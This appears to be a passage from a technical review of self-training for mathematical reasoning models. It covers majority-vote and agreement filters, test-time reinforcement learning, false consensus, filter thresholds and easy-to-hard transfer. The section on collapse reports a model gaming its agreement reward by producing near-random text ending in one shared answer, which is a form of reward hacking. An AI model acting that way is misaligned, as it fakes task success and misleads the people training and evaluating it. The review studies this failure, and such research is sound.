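Guo and colleagues grouped problems by how many of four attempts succeeded, to show that the imbalance grows. Over the rounds, problems with four successes took up more of the training data, and problems with only one took up less. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same shift would occur if the model simply improved. A hard problem that goes from one success to four changes groups but stays in the data. Giving each problem a fixed difficulty level and tracking each level's share across rounds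 would avoid this.

Solution lengths, which were tracked by level, are more informative. In the first round, harder problems had longer solutions. By the fifth round, level 5 solutions had shrunk by 56.5% to an average of 136 tokens and were the shortest of any level, while level 1 solutions had hardly changed. Some generated responses had fewer than ten tokens and no reasoning. Lucky guesses also pass a correctness filter and probably make up a larger share of the correct answers on hard problems than on easy ones. A dataset can therefore still contain hard problems after losing most of the reasoning needed to solve them.

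Using more attempts per problem helped only at first. After one round, the model trained with 16 attempts scored 3.89 points higher than the one trained with four, but after five rounds it scored 0.39 points lower.

Overall performance still levelled off above where it started. With eight attempts, Qwen2-VL-7B's average over three benchmarks rose from 31.2% before self-training to 41.0% after five rounds, slightly below its best round. The other model, InternVL2.5-4B, went from 41.7% to 48.3%.

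### Training that rewards agreement directly

When an agreement filter is used in every round, a wrong answer that passes once can become more likely to pass again. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its attempts at a question. With ten attempts and a 70% threshold, that answer has a 38% chance of passing. If it passes, and training on it raises its share to 80%, its chance of passing the next round is 88%.

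Test-time reinforcement learning speeds up this process. The model makes a group of attempts at an unlabelled problem, often one from the test itself. A program finds the most common answer and gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that matches it and 0 to the rest. An update makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the updated model produces the next group. There is usually no minimum level of agreement, so training reinforces the most common answer even when the answers are scattered.

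He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt gives the most common answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The update that best balances reward against penalty gives a new probability $p'$ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

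Filtering multiplies the odds of the leading answer by the same factor whether that answer is right or wrong. A real training update achieves only part of this increase, but as long as the leading answer stays the same and updates keep having this effect, its probability $p$ approaches 1.

Suppose 40% of attempts at a problem give the same wrong answer, 30% give the correct answer, and the rest are spread across other answers. If each update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by 1.5, after ten updates about 97% of attempts give the wrong answer and about 1.3% give the correct one. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in practice, with the correct answer remaining a competitive minority early in training and then disappearing.

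Encouraging the model to produce varied answers can slow or stop this collapse, but it doesn't identify the right answer. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove, in a simplified setting with a single problem, that encouragement that treats all answers alike leaves their ranking unchanged, so it can keep the correct answer among the attempts but can't overturn a wrong majority. In their test on MATH500, a bonus for rare answers raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but single attempts became less accurate.

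Wang and colleagues' study of majority-vote pseudo-labels provides some of the clearest evidence of a false consensus growing during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The model's most common answers were nearly all wrong from the start and stayed wrong. Agreement among its answers still rose throughout training and approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

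The model had little accuracy to lose, since only 0.8% of its attempts were right before training. Its accuracy on a much larger set of university-level multiple-choice mathematics questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, which is more worrying in practice.

Such failures are a minority. In that study's 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks, models trained with standard majority voting ended up scoring higher than the untrained model in 23 cases, scoring lower in four and collapsing in three. *CoRE* (2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 percentage points over 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

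Hard problems can gain as well. After Liao and colleagues applied majority-vote training to MATH500, a small Qwen mathematics model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 95.0% on the easiest problems (level 1) and from 22.3% to 47.0% on the hardest (level 5). Before training, its accuracy barely depended on difficulty, which suggests that many of its failures were due more to answer format than to mathematics. Training probably fixed many of these formatting failures at every level, so the model's reasoning may have improved less than its scores. Even so, the gap between easy and hard problems can widen a great deal without accuracy on hard problems falling.

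Aggregate statistics can hide a false consensus, where the model's most common answer is wrong. *TRUER* (2026) measured how often the rewards on MATH500 matched true correctness: 94.67% at the start of training and 94.21% at the end. This figure stays high even when the most common answer is wrong, because the other wrong answers correctly receive no reward. If 30% of attempts agree on a wrong answer, 10% are correct and 60% are spread across other wrong answers, the reward is right for 60% of attempts, but the model still learns the wrong answer.

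### Self-training that improves and then collapses

Agreement rewards can cause a broader failure on larger training sets. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on its own majority votes, taken over 32 attempts per problem. On MATH and past AIME problems, it initially improved about as much as a model trained on true answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, its accuracy on separate tests also rose at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply.

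At the same point, agreement jumped to nearly its maximum. The model had started to respond to nearly every problem with almost random text followed by the same final answer. Attempts that ignore the question in this way always match, so they earn a perfect score under an agreement reward.

He et al. found that the rise and fall in performance is common to several rewards based on a model's own confidence. They tested five, including majority voting, on a smaller Qwen model. Changing the training settings affected when performance fell, but even with the most stable combination, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

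In runs of 600 updates, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems from DAPO but collapsed with 512 or more. Each update used 32 problems, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest, which had 16,384. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the difference to how quickly the model can reach agreement in two ways. It can settle on an answer to each problem separately, which takes longer when there are more problems, or it can adopt a habit that produces agreement on all of them, which takes the same time however many there are. With a small set, the model settles on the separate answers first, which leaves little reward to gain from the shared habit.

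This seems to conflict with the collapse on AIME 2025, which had only 30 problems. The results probably differ because the two studies tested accuracy on different problems. Wang and colleagues tested the model on its training problems, where a wrong consensus leads directly to a score of zero. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. Its labels on those problems were soon wrong every time, yet its accuracy on two other benchmarks improved. A model can therefore come to consistently give wrong answers to particular problems without losing its general ability.

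### Collapse and the loss of hard problems

Repeated training on a model's own answers can lead to tail narrowing or collapse, which have opposite effects on the data. In tail narrowing, the filter drops hard problems because the model's attempts at them disagree. After a collapse, the attempts at each problem agree, so an agreement filter would keep nearly every problem at every difficulty level. The average difficulty of the training set would return to that of the full pool, but almost all the labels would be wrong. Someone who monitored only retention rates would see an apparent full recovery of the hard problems.

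Checking accuracy on a few problems with known answers would show the difference. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding out 1% of the DAPO dataset for this check was enough to let them stop training close to its best point.

Removing hard problems can even protect against collapse. Shafayat and colleagues ranked the DAPO problems by how much the untrained model's answers agreed with each other and kept the top third, which amounts to applying an agreement filter once. Training on this easier subset greatly delayed the collapse, and at least in this experiment, that mattered more than losing the hard problems. The model was still improving after three passes through the data and performed about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with true answers.

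Fixing the labels in advance, using the untrained model's majority answers, also helped. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The model could no longer earn reward by changing what counted as correct. But a problem that the untrained model got wrong keeps its wrong label even after the trained model has learned to solve it.

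## How the strictness of the filter affects accuracy

Raising the threshold of an agreement filter makes a larger share of the labels correct, but it also leaves fewer examples and shifts the mix of problems towards easy ones. Better labels usually help the trained model and having less data usually hurts it, so its accuracy can rise and then fall as the threshold goes up. Plotting accuracy against the threshold doesn't by itself show how much of the fall comes from losing hard problems.

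Training on four different sets would separate the effects. Let $U$ be the unfiltered data and $F$ the filtered data. Let $U_n$ be a random subset of $U$ with as many problems as $F$, and let $U_{n,m}$ be a subset of the same size that also matches $F$'s mix of difficulty levels and topics. If $A(\cdot)$ is the test accuracy after training on a set, then

$$A(F)-A(U) = \underbrace{A(U_n)-A(U)}_{\text{size}} + \underbrace{A(U_{n,m})-A(U_n)}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{A(F)-A(U_{n,m})}_{\text{labels}}.$$

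No published study appears to have used all four sets, but different studies isolate different parts of this sum.

### Accuracy at each threshold

Shi and colleagues compared unfiltered data with data filtered at thresholds from 30% to 100%. Llama 3 70B learned from labels written by Llama 3 8B Instruct, and DeepSeek 67B learned from DeepSeek 7B Chat. Their test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training data | Llama 3, MATH500 | DeepSeek, MATH500 | Llama 3, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K |
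|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2 | 16.8 | 75.2 | 62.4 |
| 30% threshold | 27.2 | 21.2 | 79.4 | 68.7 |
| 40% | 29.8 | 19.6 | 79.5 | 71.0 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 17.6 | 79.0 | 69.7 |
| 60% | 31.4 | 15.8 | 80.1 | 70.4 |
| 70% | 34.4 | 16.4 | 80.3 | 71.1 |
| 80% | 33.2 | 15.0 | 80.1 | 69.1 |
| 90% | 32.6 | 12.0 | 80.1 | 68.4 |
| 100% | 22.6 | not reported | 78.2 | 67.6 |
| True answers | 33.2 | 19.6 | 80.4 | 75.7 |

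On MATH500, the Llama model did best at a threshold of 70%. At 100% it scored slightly below its own labeller, which solves 23.8%. The DeepSeek model did best at the loosest threshold and got worse almost steadily from there. On GSM8K, the Llama model's accuracy hardly changed between 30% and 90%, and it dipped at 100%. (In one place, the paper gives the unfiltered Llama result on MATH500 as 18.2%, but the PGR reported with it matches 27.2%.)

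Some of these differences could be luck. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 2 percentage points for an accuracy of 30% on 500 problems. For the difference between two models, it is about 2.9 points if their errors are unrelated. The true figure is probably lower, because both models answer the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones. If exactly one of the models is right on 20% of the problems, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points.

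Even if the errors are unrelated, the Llama model's rise from 27.2% to 34.4% is about 2.5 standard errors, its fall from 32.6% to 22.6% between the last two thresholds is about 3.6, and the DeepSeek model's fall from 21.2% to 12.0% is about four, so these changes are probably real. The Llama scores at 70%, 80% and 90% are too close to rank, and DeepSeek's 4.4-point gain over no filter is only 1.8 standard errors. The highest of eight scores also tends to overstate how good its threshold is. If all eight thresholds were equally good, the top score would still tend to be two or three points above the average.

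A larger test supports part of the DeepSeek result. On all 5,000 MATH test problems, the DeepSeek model scored 20.0% at a threshold of 30%, 17.6% at 40% and 16.8% at 50%. The standard error of the difference between two scores is about 0.8 points, so the model trained at the 30% threshold is better than the other two, though new training runs might give different results.

A paired bootstrap would make better use of the 500-problem results. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses one to compare ways of choosing 1,000 training examples. The bootstrap redraws the test problems at random 10,000 times, keeping both models' results on each problem together, and finds the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences between the models.

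Shi and colleagues attribute the decline at high thresholds to the loss of difficult and varied problems. Their experiment can't establish this because they didn't hold the size of the dataset fixed. They trained for two passes through the data in batches of 128. With one solution per problem, the full 6,000 MATH problems would give about 94 updates, while 1,000 problems left after filtering would give about 16. A model trained for so few updates may do badly regardless of how difficult its data is.

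The gains at low thresholds are also hard to interpret. The filtered sets use the most common of ten answers and leave out badly formatted responses, while the unfiltered baseline seems to use the weak model's answers directly. Part of the four-point jump on GSM8K at a 30% threshold may therefore come from voting and removing badly formatted responses rather than from removing uncertain problems.

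All the Llama scores on MATH500 are also surprisingly low. Tong and colleagues measured 44.0% on the full MATH test for Llama 3 70B without fine-tuning, using only worked examples in the prompt, which is about ten points above the best result in the threshold experiment. The experiment may therefore mostly measure how well each training set draws out skills the model already has, and much less how well it teaches new ones.

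### Why the best threshold varies

The same threshold removes much more data when the labeller is weak. Let $A$ be the labeller's average accuracy per attempt, and let $s$ be the share of problems on which at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts are correct. Those problems alone contribute at least $s\tau$ to the average, so

$$s \le \frac{A}{\tau}.$$

DeepSeek 7B Chat solves 11.4% of MATH500. If it does equally well on the training problems, at most 13% of them (about 760 of 6,000) can pass a 90% threshold with a correct label. At its best threshold, 30%, the limit is 38%, or about 2,280 problems. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, which solves 23.8% of MATH500, the limit at its best threshold, 70%, is 34%, or about 2,040 problems. The similarity between these two limits could be a coincidence, since the real numbers of correct labels are lower, but it would be expected if both strong models needed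 a certain amount of correctly labelled data.

With a weaker labeller, fewer problems reach a high level of agreement, so a strict filter leaves less training data. Its labels are also probably less reliable at any given level of agreement, which is a reason to filter more strictly, but the shortage of data seems to have mattered more in this comparison.

GSM8K is less sensitive to the threshold because Llama 3 8B Instruct solves about 75% of it. The model's attempts agree closely on most problems, so thresholds from 30% to 90% keep similar sets of problems. A 100% threshold is much stricter than a 90% threshold, because one differing answer in ten attempts removes the problem. If each attempt has a 90% chance of giving the leading answer, the problem passes a 90% threshold 74% of the time and a 100% threshold only 35% of the time.

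Filtering also helps less when most labels are already right. Shi and colleagues tried a probability-based filter on SciQ, a set of science questions on which their weak model was 83.8% accurate. The filter raised the accuracy of two stronger models by only 0.4 and 0.8 points.

### Comparing filters at equal size

The FLAMES study by Seegmiller and colleagues controls for dataset size, which the threshold experiment does not. They tried six ways of cleaning their 150,000 synthetic problems. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on everything each method kept, and then on random samples of 45,000 problems, the size of the smallest set.

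| Method | Problems kept | MATH, all kept data | MATH, 45,000 problems | GSM8K, all kept data | GSM8K, 45,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 56.4% | 56.4% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Judged solvable, best-scored attempt | 70,000 | 57.9% | 56.3% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| Judged solvable, first attempt | 70,000 | 58.2% | 55.6% | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 59.4% | 56.1% | 84.5% | 82.0% |
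| No filter, first attempt | 150,000 | 61.1% | 55.8% | 84.8% | 83.4% |
| No filter, majority answer if there is one | 150,000 | 60.9% | 56.6% | 86.4% | 83.0% |

Strict agreement, which kept only the 45,000 problems with full agreement, lowered accuracy on MATH by 4.7 points compared with no filter, from 61.1% to 56.4%. Cutting the unfiltered data to the same size at random lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, to 55.8%, so the loss of data accounts for the whole decline. At equal size, strict agreement scored 0.6 points higher than random selection, and all six methods scored within one point of each other, which is about one standard error of a difference on 5,000 problems.

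The effect of dataset size here includes the effect of more training. Every model made five passes through its data, so the one trained on 150,000 problems received more than three times as many updates as the one trained on 45,000. Training both for the same number of updates would show how much of the benefit came from the additional problems.

Wrong labels did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The filter that required at least two of three answers to match dropped 60,000 problems on which all three differed. At most one of three different answers can be right, so the first attempt is right at most a third of the time. Unless the program often failed to recognise equivalent answers, at least 40,000 of the first attempts must be wrong. Adding these problems back, with the first attempt as the solution, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 60.9% on MATH and from 84.5% to 86.4% on GSM8K, though neither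 gain is conclusive by itself.

A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many useful steps. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) explains a similar result this way for models that answer questions through long web searches. Accuracy was 41.6% after training on all 3,682 recorded conversations, 39.3% after training on the 2,030 that remained when the incorrect ones were removed, and 36.5% after training on 2,030 chosen at random. Using correct conversations instead of random ones raised accuracy by 2.8 points at equal size, which did not make up for the 5.1 points lost by training on fewer conversations.

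In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found that a less accurate filter can work better because it keeps more data. They trained a model to judge answers to questions about images. Choosing the preferred answers by majority vote worked better than using known correct answers, partly because more examples survived the later filtering. When they reduced the majority-vote data to the same size, the advantage shrank but didn't disappear.

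Solution quality still matters when it changes across the whole dataset. In another experiment with about 50,000 problems, Seegmiller and colleagues had a weaker mathematics model write all the solutions. Accuracy on MATH fell from 56.4% to 49.3%, a much larger difference than any between the six filters at equal dataset size.

The mix of problems may still affect accuracy, despite the equal-size results. Strict agreement improves the labels but probably removes hard problems, so the net gain of 0.6 points could be a larger gain from better labels, mostly offset by a loss from the change in mix. Accuracy could also shift between difficulty levels without changing the overall score. If level 5 makes up 27% of the test problems, a loss of 3 points at that level would cancel a gain of 1.1 points at every other level.

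Seegmiller and colleagues compared the filters only on GSM8K and MATH. They used harder tests, including OlympiadBench, only for models trained on unfiltered data. Their comparison therefore does not show whether a strict filter harms performance on competition problems, where a shortage of hard training problems would be most likely to matter.

### Changing only the mix of problems

Tong and colleagues compared two datasets that matched in size and in the correctness of final answers but differed in their mix of easy and hard problems. Each contained about 590,000 solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training problems. One came from ordinary rejection sampling, which favours easy problems. For the other, they sampled hard problems more often to get more correct solutions to them. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on each dataset, with results for ordinary rejection sampling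 first.

| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeekMath 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.3 → 81.1 | 81.7 → 81.1 | 88.2 → 86.8 | 90.3 → 89.6 |
| MATH | 38.7 → 45.5 | 39.7 → 46.6 | 53.0 → 53.6 | 53.1 → 56.1 |
| CollegeMath | 24.2 → 29.4 | 23.9 → 28.8 | 41.9 → 40.7 | 36.8 → 37.9 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 35.6 → 45.1 | 41.7 → 48.0 | 60.2 → 61.6 | 62.8 → 64.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 8.7 → 14.7 | 9.3 → 14.5 | 19.1 → 21.7 | 19.3 → 20.0 |
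| TheoremQA | 16.2 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 19.4 | 27.2 → 32.2 | 28.6 → 28.2 |
| Average | 34.3 → 38.8 | 35.2 → 39.7 | 48.3 → 49.4 | 48.5 → 49.3 |

The two smaller general models gained almost seven points on MATH, or about seven standard errors. Their gains on OlympiadBench are smaller in points but large relative to their starting scores. GSM8K accuracy fell slightly for all four models, so the extra practice on hard problems may have slightly reduced accuracy on easy ones.

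Most of the benefit came from removing the bias towards easy problems. A third dataset, designed to have the same number of correct solutions to every problem, raised the average by 3.1 points for Mistral and 3.5 for Llama 3 8B. Favouring hard problems added only another 1.4 and 1.0 points. When Tong and colleagues added only one correct solution for each problem that ordinary sampling had missed, accuracy on MATH barely improved. Hard problems seem to need several solutions each before they affect what the model learns.

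These results are compatible with the FLAMES comparison, partly because FLAMES tested its filters on DeepSeek-Math-7B, a model that gained little from a better mix on the tests FLAMES used. Tong and colleagues found that a better mix raised the model's score by only 0.6 points on MATH and lowered it by 1.4 on GSM8K. The model's clearest gains were on TheoremQA and OlympiadBench, which the FLAMES filter comparison left out. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model's extensive mathematical pretraining had already covered most of what the MATH training problems could teach. It passed 50% on MATH after only a few thousand examples, and nearly a million raised its score by only about three more points.

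The experiments also differed in what they removed. Each of the 150,000 FLAMES problems had one solution, so filtering reduced the variety of problems. Tong and colleagues kept the set of problems fixed and changed the number of solutions to each. They also checked every final answer, so more accurate labels couldn't hide the effect of changing the mix, as they could in FLAMES.

FLAMES provides weak evidence that harder problems help when the size of the training set is fixed. Training on 150,000 unfiltered problems, produced by making existing problems more complex, led to 61.0% accuracy on MATH and 25.2% on OlympiadBench, compared with 57.5% and 22.5% for the same number of unfiltered paraphrased problems. However, the sets differ in more than difficulty, since paraphrases add few new ideas.

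Harder problems may also stop helping as the amount of data grows. *SPARQ* (2025), a study of machine-written problems, found that selecting the harder ones helped very slightly with little data but worsened results with more. Its explanation is that a large dataset already contains enough hard problems. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) describes a method for choosing training examples for reasoning models. Leaving out the step that removes easy examples lowered accuracy by 0.93%.

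### The case for filtering more

Whether an uncertain example is worth keeping depends on how much harm a wrong solution does. Suppose a correct solution adds $g$ to the model's performance and a wrong one subtracts $h$. An example that is correct with probability $p$ is worth keeping if

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,h > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

If a wrong solution does half as much harm as a correct one does good, examples are worth keeping when they have more than a one-in-three chance of being correct. If wrong solutions do no harm, every example is worth keeping. In practice, neither the benefit of a correct solution, $g$, nor the harm of a wrong one, $h$, is constant. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that the coverage an example adds determines its value only when labels are clean. Otherwise, the value also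 depends on the label's error and on how that error combines with the model's existing bias.

In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), replacing 75% of the answers with wrong ones lowered accuracy by 5.7 points under ordinary fine-tuning, leaving the model 4.4 points below where it had started. The paper's own method lost only 1.9 points. In that method, a second copy of the model reads the generated answer, and the model in training learns from that copy instead of imitating the answer. Filtering still helped this method, which gained 5.2 points without a filter, another 2.7 with a check on the answers, and another 2.3 with a consensus requirement.

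Even correct solutions may be worth removing. In *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that some correct solutions look so unlike human ones that they make poor training material. Importance weighting is a statistical method for making one dataset represent another. It weights each example by how common such examples are in the target data, divided by how common they are in the training data.

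Those frequencies are difficult to estimate for long texts, so Jiang and colleagues use a rough substitute. They take the average surprisal of a small set of human-written solutions, $\bar{U}_{\text{human}}$, and compare it with the surprisal $U(o)$ of each generated attempt:

$$w(o) = \max\left(\frac{\bar{U}_{\text{human}}}{U(o)},\ \frac{U(o)}{\bar{U}_{\text{human}}}\right).$$

A weight of 1 means the attempt is as predictable to the model as a typical human solution. On GSM8K, human solutions have an average surprisal of 2.06, so attempts with surprisals of 1.03 and 4.12 both get a weight of 2. The method therefore removes solutions that are unusually predictable as well as those that are unusually unpredictable. An ordinary surprisal filter would keep the predictable ones.

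Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B attempt each question 15 times and kept the attempts that gave the most common answer. They then discarded the 20% with the highest weights. Average accuracy over six datasets rose from 34.0% to 40.4%, and on GSM8K from 27.9% to 37.6%. Some of the discarded attempts repeated themselves or went off topic, some skipped essential steps, and some reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

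They also compared this with a filter that keeps the 80% of examples the model is least uncertain about, measured by how widely its answers vary. That filter, which is similar to an agreement filter, raised the average to only 35.2% and lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 22.7%. Both filters kept the same share of the data, so the gap of almost 15 points comes from which examples they removed.

The gain may not come entirely from removing atypical but correct solutions. The share of wrong answers generally rose with the weight, so the filter also reduced the share of wrong answers in the training data. The method needs some human-written solutions, up to 5% of the size of the training set, though accuracy on GSM8K changed by only about half a point when the researchers used different samples of 50 or 100. Discarding too much was harmful here as well. The best share to keep varied by task, but about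 80% was generally a reasonable choice.

As in the threshold experiment, the untrained model started from a low score. Llama 3 8B scored 7.0% on GSM8K in this study, whereas Tong and colleagues measured 51.0% for the same model with worked examples in the prompt. The filter may have helped mainly by removing badly formed solutions, which would matter less for a model that already writes clear ones.

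In principle, importance weights could also correct the mix of problems. If level 5 makes up 27% of the target problems and 11% of the filtered ones, giving each remaining level 5 problem a weight of about 2.5 would restore its share. But weighting can't bring back a kind of problem that the filter has removed entirely, and it would magnify the effect of any wrong consensus answers among the problems given more weight. Jiang and colleagues' weights don't make this correction, because they compare predictability rather than difficulty or topic. When the researchers used their estimates to weight examples during training instead of discarding some, average accuracy was 34.2%, almost the same as without weights.

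A large-scale result also favours strict filtering, though not for mathematics. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open model, compares a broad filter that kept about 1.83 million examples with a strict quality filter that kept about 1.15 million. The strict filter raised the average over six benchmarks from 67.98 to 68.83 but lowered the MATH500 score from 77.6 to 75.4, a drop small enough to be chance. Even so, a higher average over many skills does not rule out a loss in mathematics.

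### What still applies to stronger models

Current models are much more capable than most of those in these experiments. Chen and colleagues report that even the small Qwen3-4B solves 94.8% of MATH500 when it reasons at length and 84.1% when it doesn't. The best Llama 3 70B result in the threshold experiment was 34.4%. If Qwen3-4B labelled MATH problems, few answers would be wrong and few problems would have low agreement, so the choice of threshold would matter much less.

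The same trade-off probably applies to harder problems. Without long reasoning, Qwen3-4B solves 10.8% of the problems from HMMT 2025, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students. That is close to DeepSeek 7B Chat's 11.4% on MATH500, and a strict threshold would leave just as little correctly labelled data. But the thresholds of 30% and 70% don't carry over, because they depended on the labellers, the problems and the length of training.

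Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics solutions may also help stronger models less, however good the filter is. Chen and colleagues list results in which fine-tuning on reference solutions raised Qwen3-4B's average over five benchmarks by 1.8 points without long reasoning and lowered it by 0.1 points with it. Qwen3-8B's average fell by 0.1 points without long reasoning and rose by 0.1 points with it. If reference solutions change accuracy so little, cleaner pseudo-labels are unlikely to help much more in that form of training.

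The mix of problems also affects results under another form of training. Chen and colleagues tested a method in which a copy of the model reads the reference solution and scores the model's own attempt word by word. They compared training on all 29,434 problems with training on only the most uncertain 30% or so, where the model's attempts disagreed most. An agreement filter would make the opposite selection. When answering without long reasoning, Qwen3-8B gained 9.7 points from the uncertain problems and 6.8 from the full set. With long reasoning, Qwen3-4B gained 3.0 points from the uncertain problems and 2.5 from the full set. In the other cases, training on the uncertain problems worked about as well as training on the full set, or better.

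This comparison largely separates the effect of the number of training problems from the effect of their mix. Each run consisted of 150 updates on 32 problems each, or 4,800 in total, which is fewer than either pool contained, so both models trained on the same number of problems. Every problem had a reference solution. Choosing uncertain problems is safe here only because these solutions are reliable, since the model's own majority answers to such problems are often wrong.

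## Whether training on easier problems carries over to harder ones

Filtering out hard problems matters only if training on the easier ones that remain can't replace training on hard ones. Some studies find that a model trained on easy problems does nearly as well on hard ones as a model trained on hard problems, while others find that the benefit shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared.

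### Results in favour of easy problems

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured a model's accuracy on hard questions after it had learned from easy examples, from hard examples, or from none. They summarised the comparison as the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

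Supervision gap recovered (SGR) is 100% if easy examples help as much as hard ones, and 0% if they don't help at all. For Llama 2 70B, it was between 70% and 100% on school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K. The result held for six human measures of difficulty, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps.

These experiments used very little data. The main ones put eight or ten solved examples in the model's prompt instead of retraining it. The fine-tuning experiments used only 160 examples, to save enough hard questions for testing. The comparison closest to what an agreement filter does is fine-tuning on short GSM8K problems (two or three steps) and testing on long ones (six to eleven steps). Fine-tuning on easy problems seemed to carry over less well there than easy examples did on the other datasets.

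Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones if the hard ones have worse labels. On the high-school and college questions, easy examples gave better results once 10% of their labels and 20% of the hard examples' labels were wrong. Pseudo-labels on hard problems often have much higher error rates than that, so this result favours filtering.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested transfer within MATH. They fine-tuned Llemma, an open mathematics model, on solutions to problems at all five levels or only at levels 1 to 3. Leaving out the hard problems lowered the 34-billion-parameter version's accuracy on MATH500 from 35.4% to 32.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, they also report accuracy on easy and hard test problems separately:

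| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, levels 1–5 | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Fine-tuning, levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Or on all problems, with a reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The reward model in the last row is a second model that scores each step of a solution. It learned only from easy problems, so no run in the last three rows used reference solutions or answers to hard problems.

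The scores on hard problems correspond to between 36 and 42 correct answers out of 262, so chance could explain all the differences between them. Leaving levels 4 and 5 out of training did not measurably lower these scores. But this model may have been too weak to learn from hard problems, in which case the result doesn't show that easy problems can replace them. Results from another set of runs, which started from a different collection of solutions, are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning on easy problems raised accuracy from 28.2% to 42.0% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.1% on levels 4 and 5.

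The ability to judge solutions carried over to harder problems better than the ability to write them. The 34-billion-parameter Llemma scored 52.5% on MATH500 when a reward model trained on easy problems weighted the votes among 1,024 attempts per problem. A plain majority vote over 256 attempts gave 46.0%.

The FLAMES study by Seegmiller and colleagues tested a larger increase in difficulty, from GSM8K and MATH to olympiad problems. DeepSeek-Math-7B solved 5.3% of a 675-problem subset of OlympiadBench before any fine-tuning, and its developers' instruction-tuned version solved 13.8%. Training on paraphrased GSM8K and MATH problems brought the score to 22.5%, and training on more complicated versions brought it to 25.2%. The added complexity therefore accounts for at most 2.7 points of the 11.4-point improvement over the instruction-tuned version.

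This is good evidence that a model can improve on olympiad problems without training on any. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because the original MATH problems include levels 4 and 5, which a strict agreement filter would mostly remove. A stronger mathematics model also wrote the solutions, so some of the gain may come from imitating its methods.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, describe a method called EasyRL that uses reference answers only for easy problems. They took 20,000 problems from DeepMath-103K and gave the model answers to 2,000 easy ones, with difficulty ratings of 3 to 4.5. The other 18,000 had ratings of 5 to 10 and no answers. The average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

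| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 38.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on the 2,000 easy problems | 35.7% | 43.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on all 20,000, with answers | 39.5% | 49.5% |
| EasyRL | 40.3% | 50.6% |

The second row is the real test of transfer. Training on easy problems alone produced about 45% of the improvement from training on the full set, and part of the shortfall may come from having a tenth as many problems. EasyRL made up the difference by having the model pseudo-label the hard problems and then train on them. Despite the paper's title, the method therefore needs hard problems, though not their answers.

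### Evidence that transfer fades with distance

In the most fine-grained test, Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks by the item response ratings described earlier, which reflect the results of thousands of language models, and split them into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned a model on one group and measured how much its accuracy changed on the other nine. They repeated this for every group and for seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

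The gains were largest on the groups closest in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Qwen2.5 14B did well on neighbouring easy groups after training on the easiest tenth, but its results fell quickly from about the sixth group onwards. Transfer from hard questions to easy ones was also poor. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at the easy ones.

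The pattern varied by dataset and model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any group changed little. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer and the Llama models almost none.

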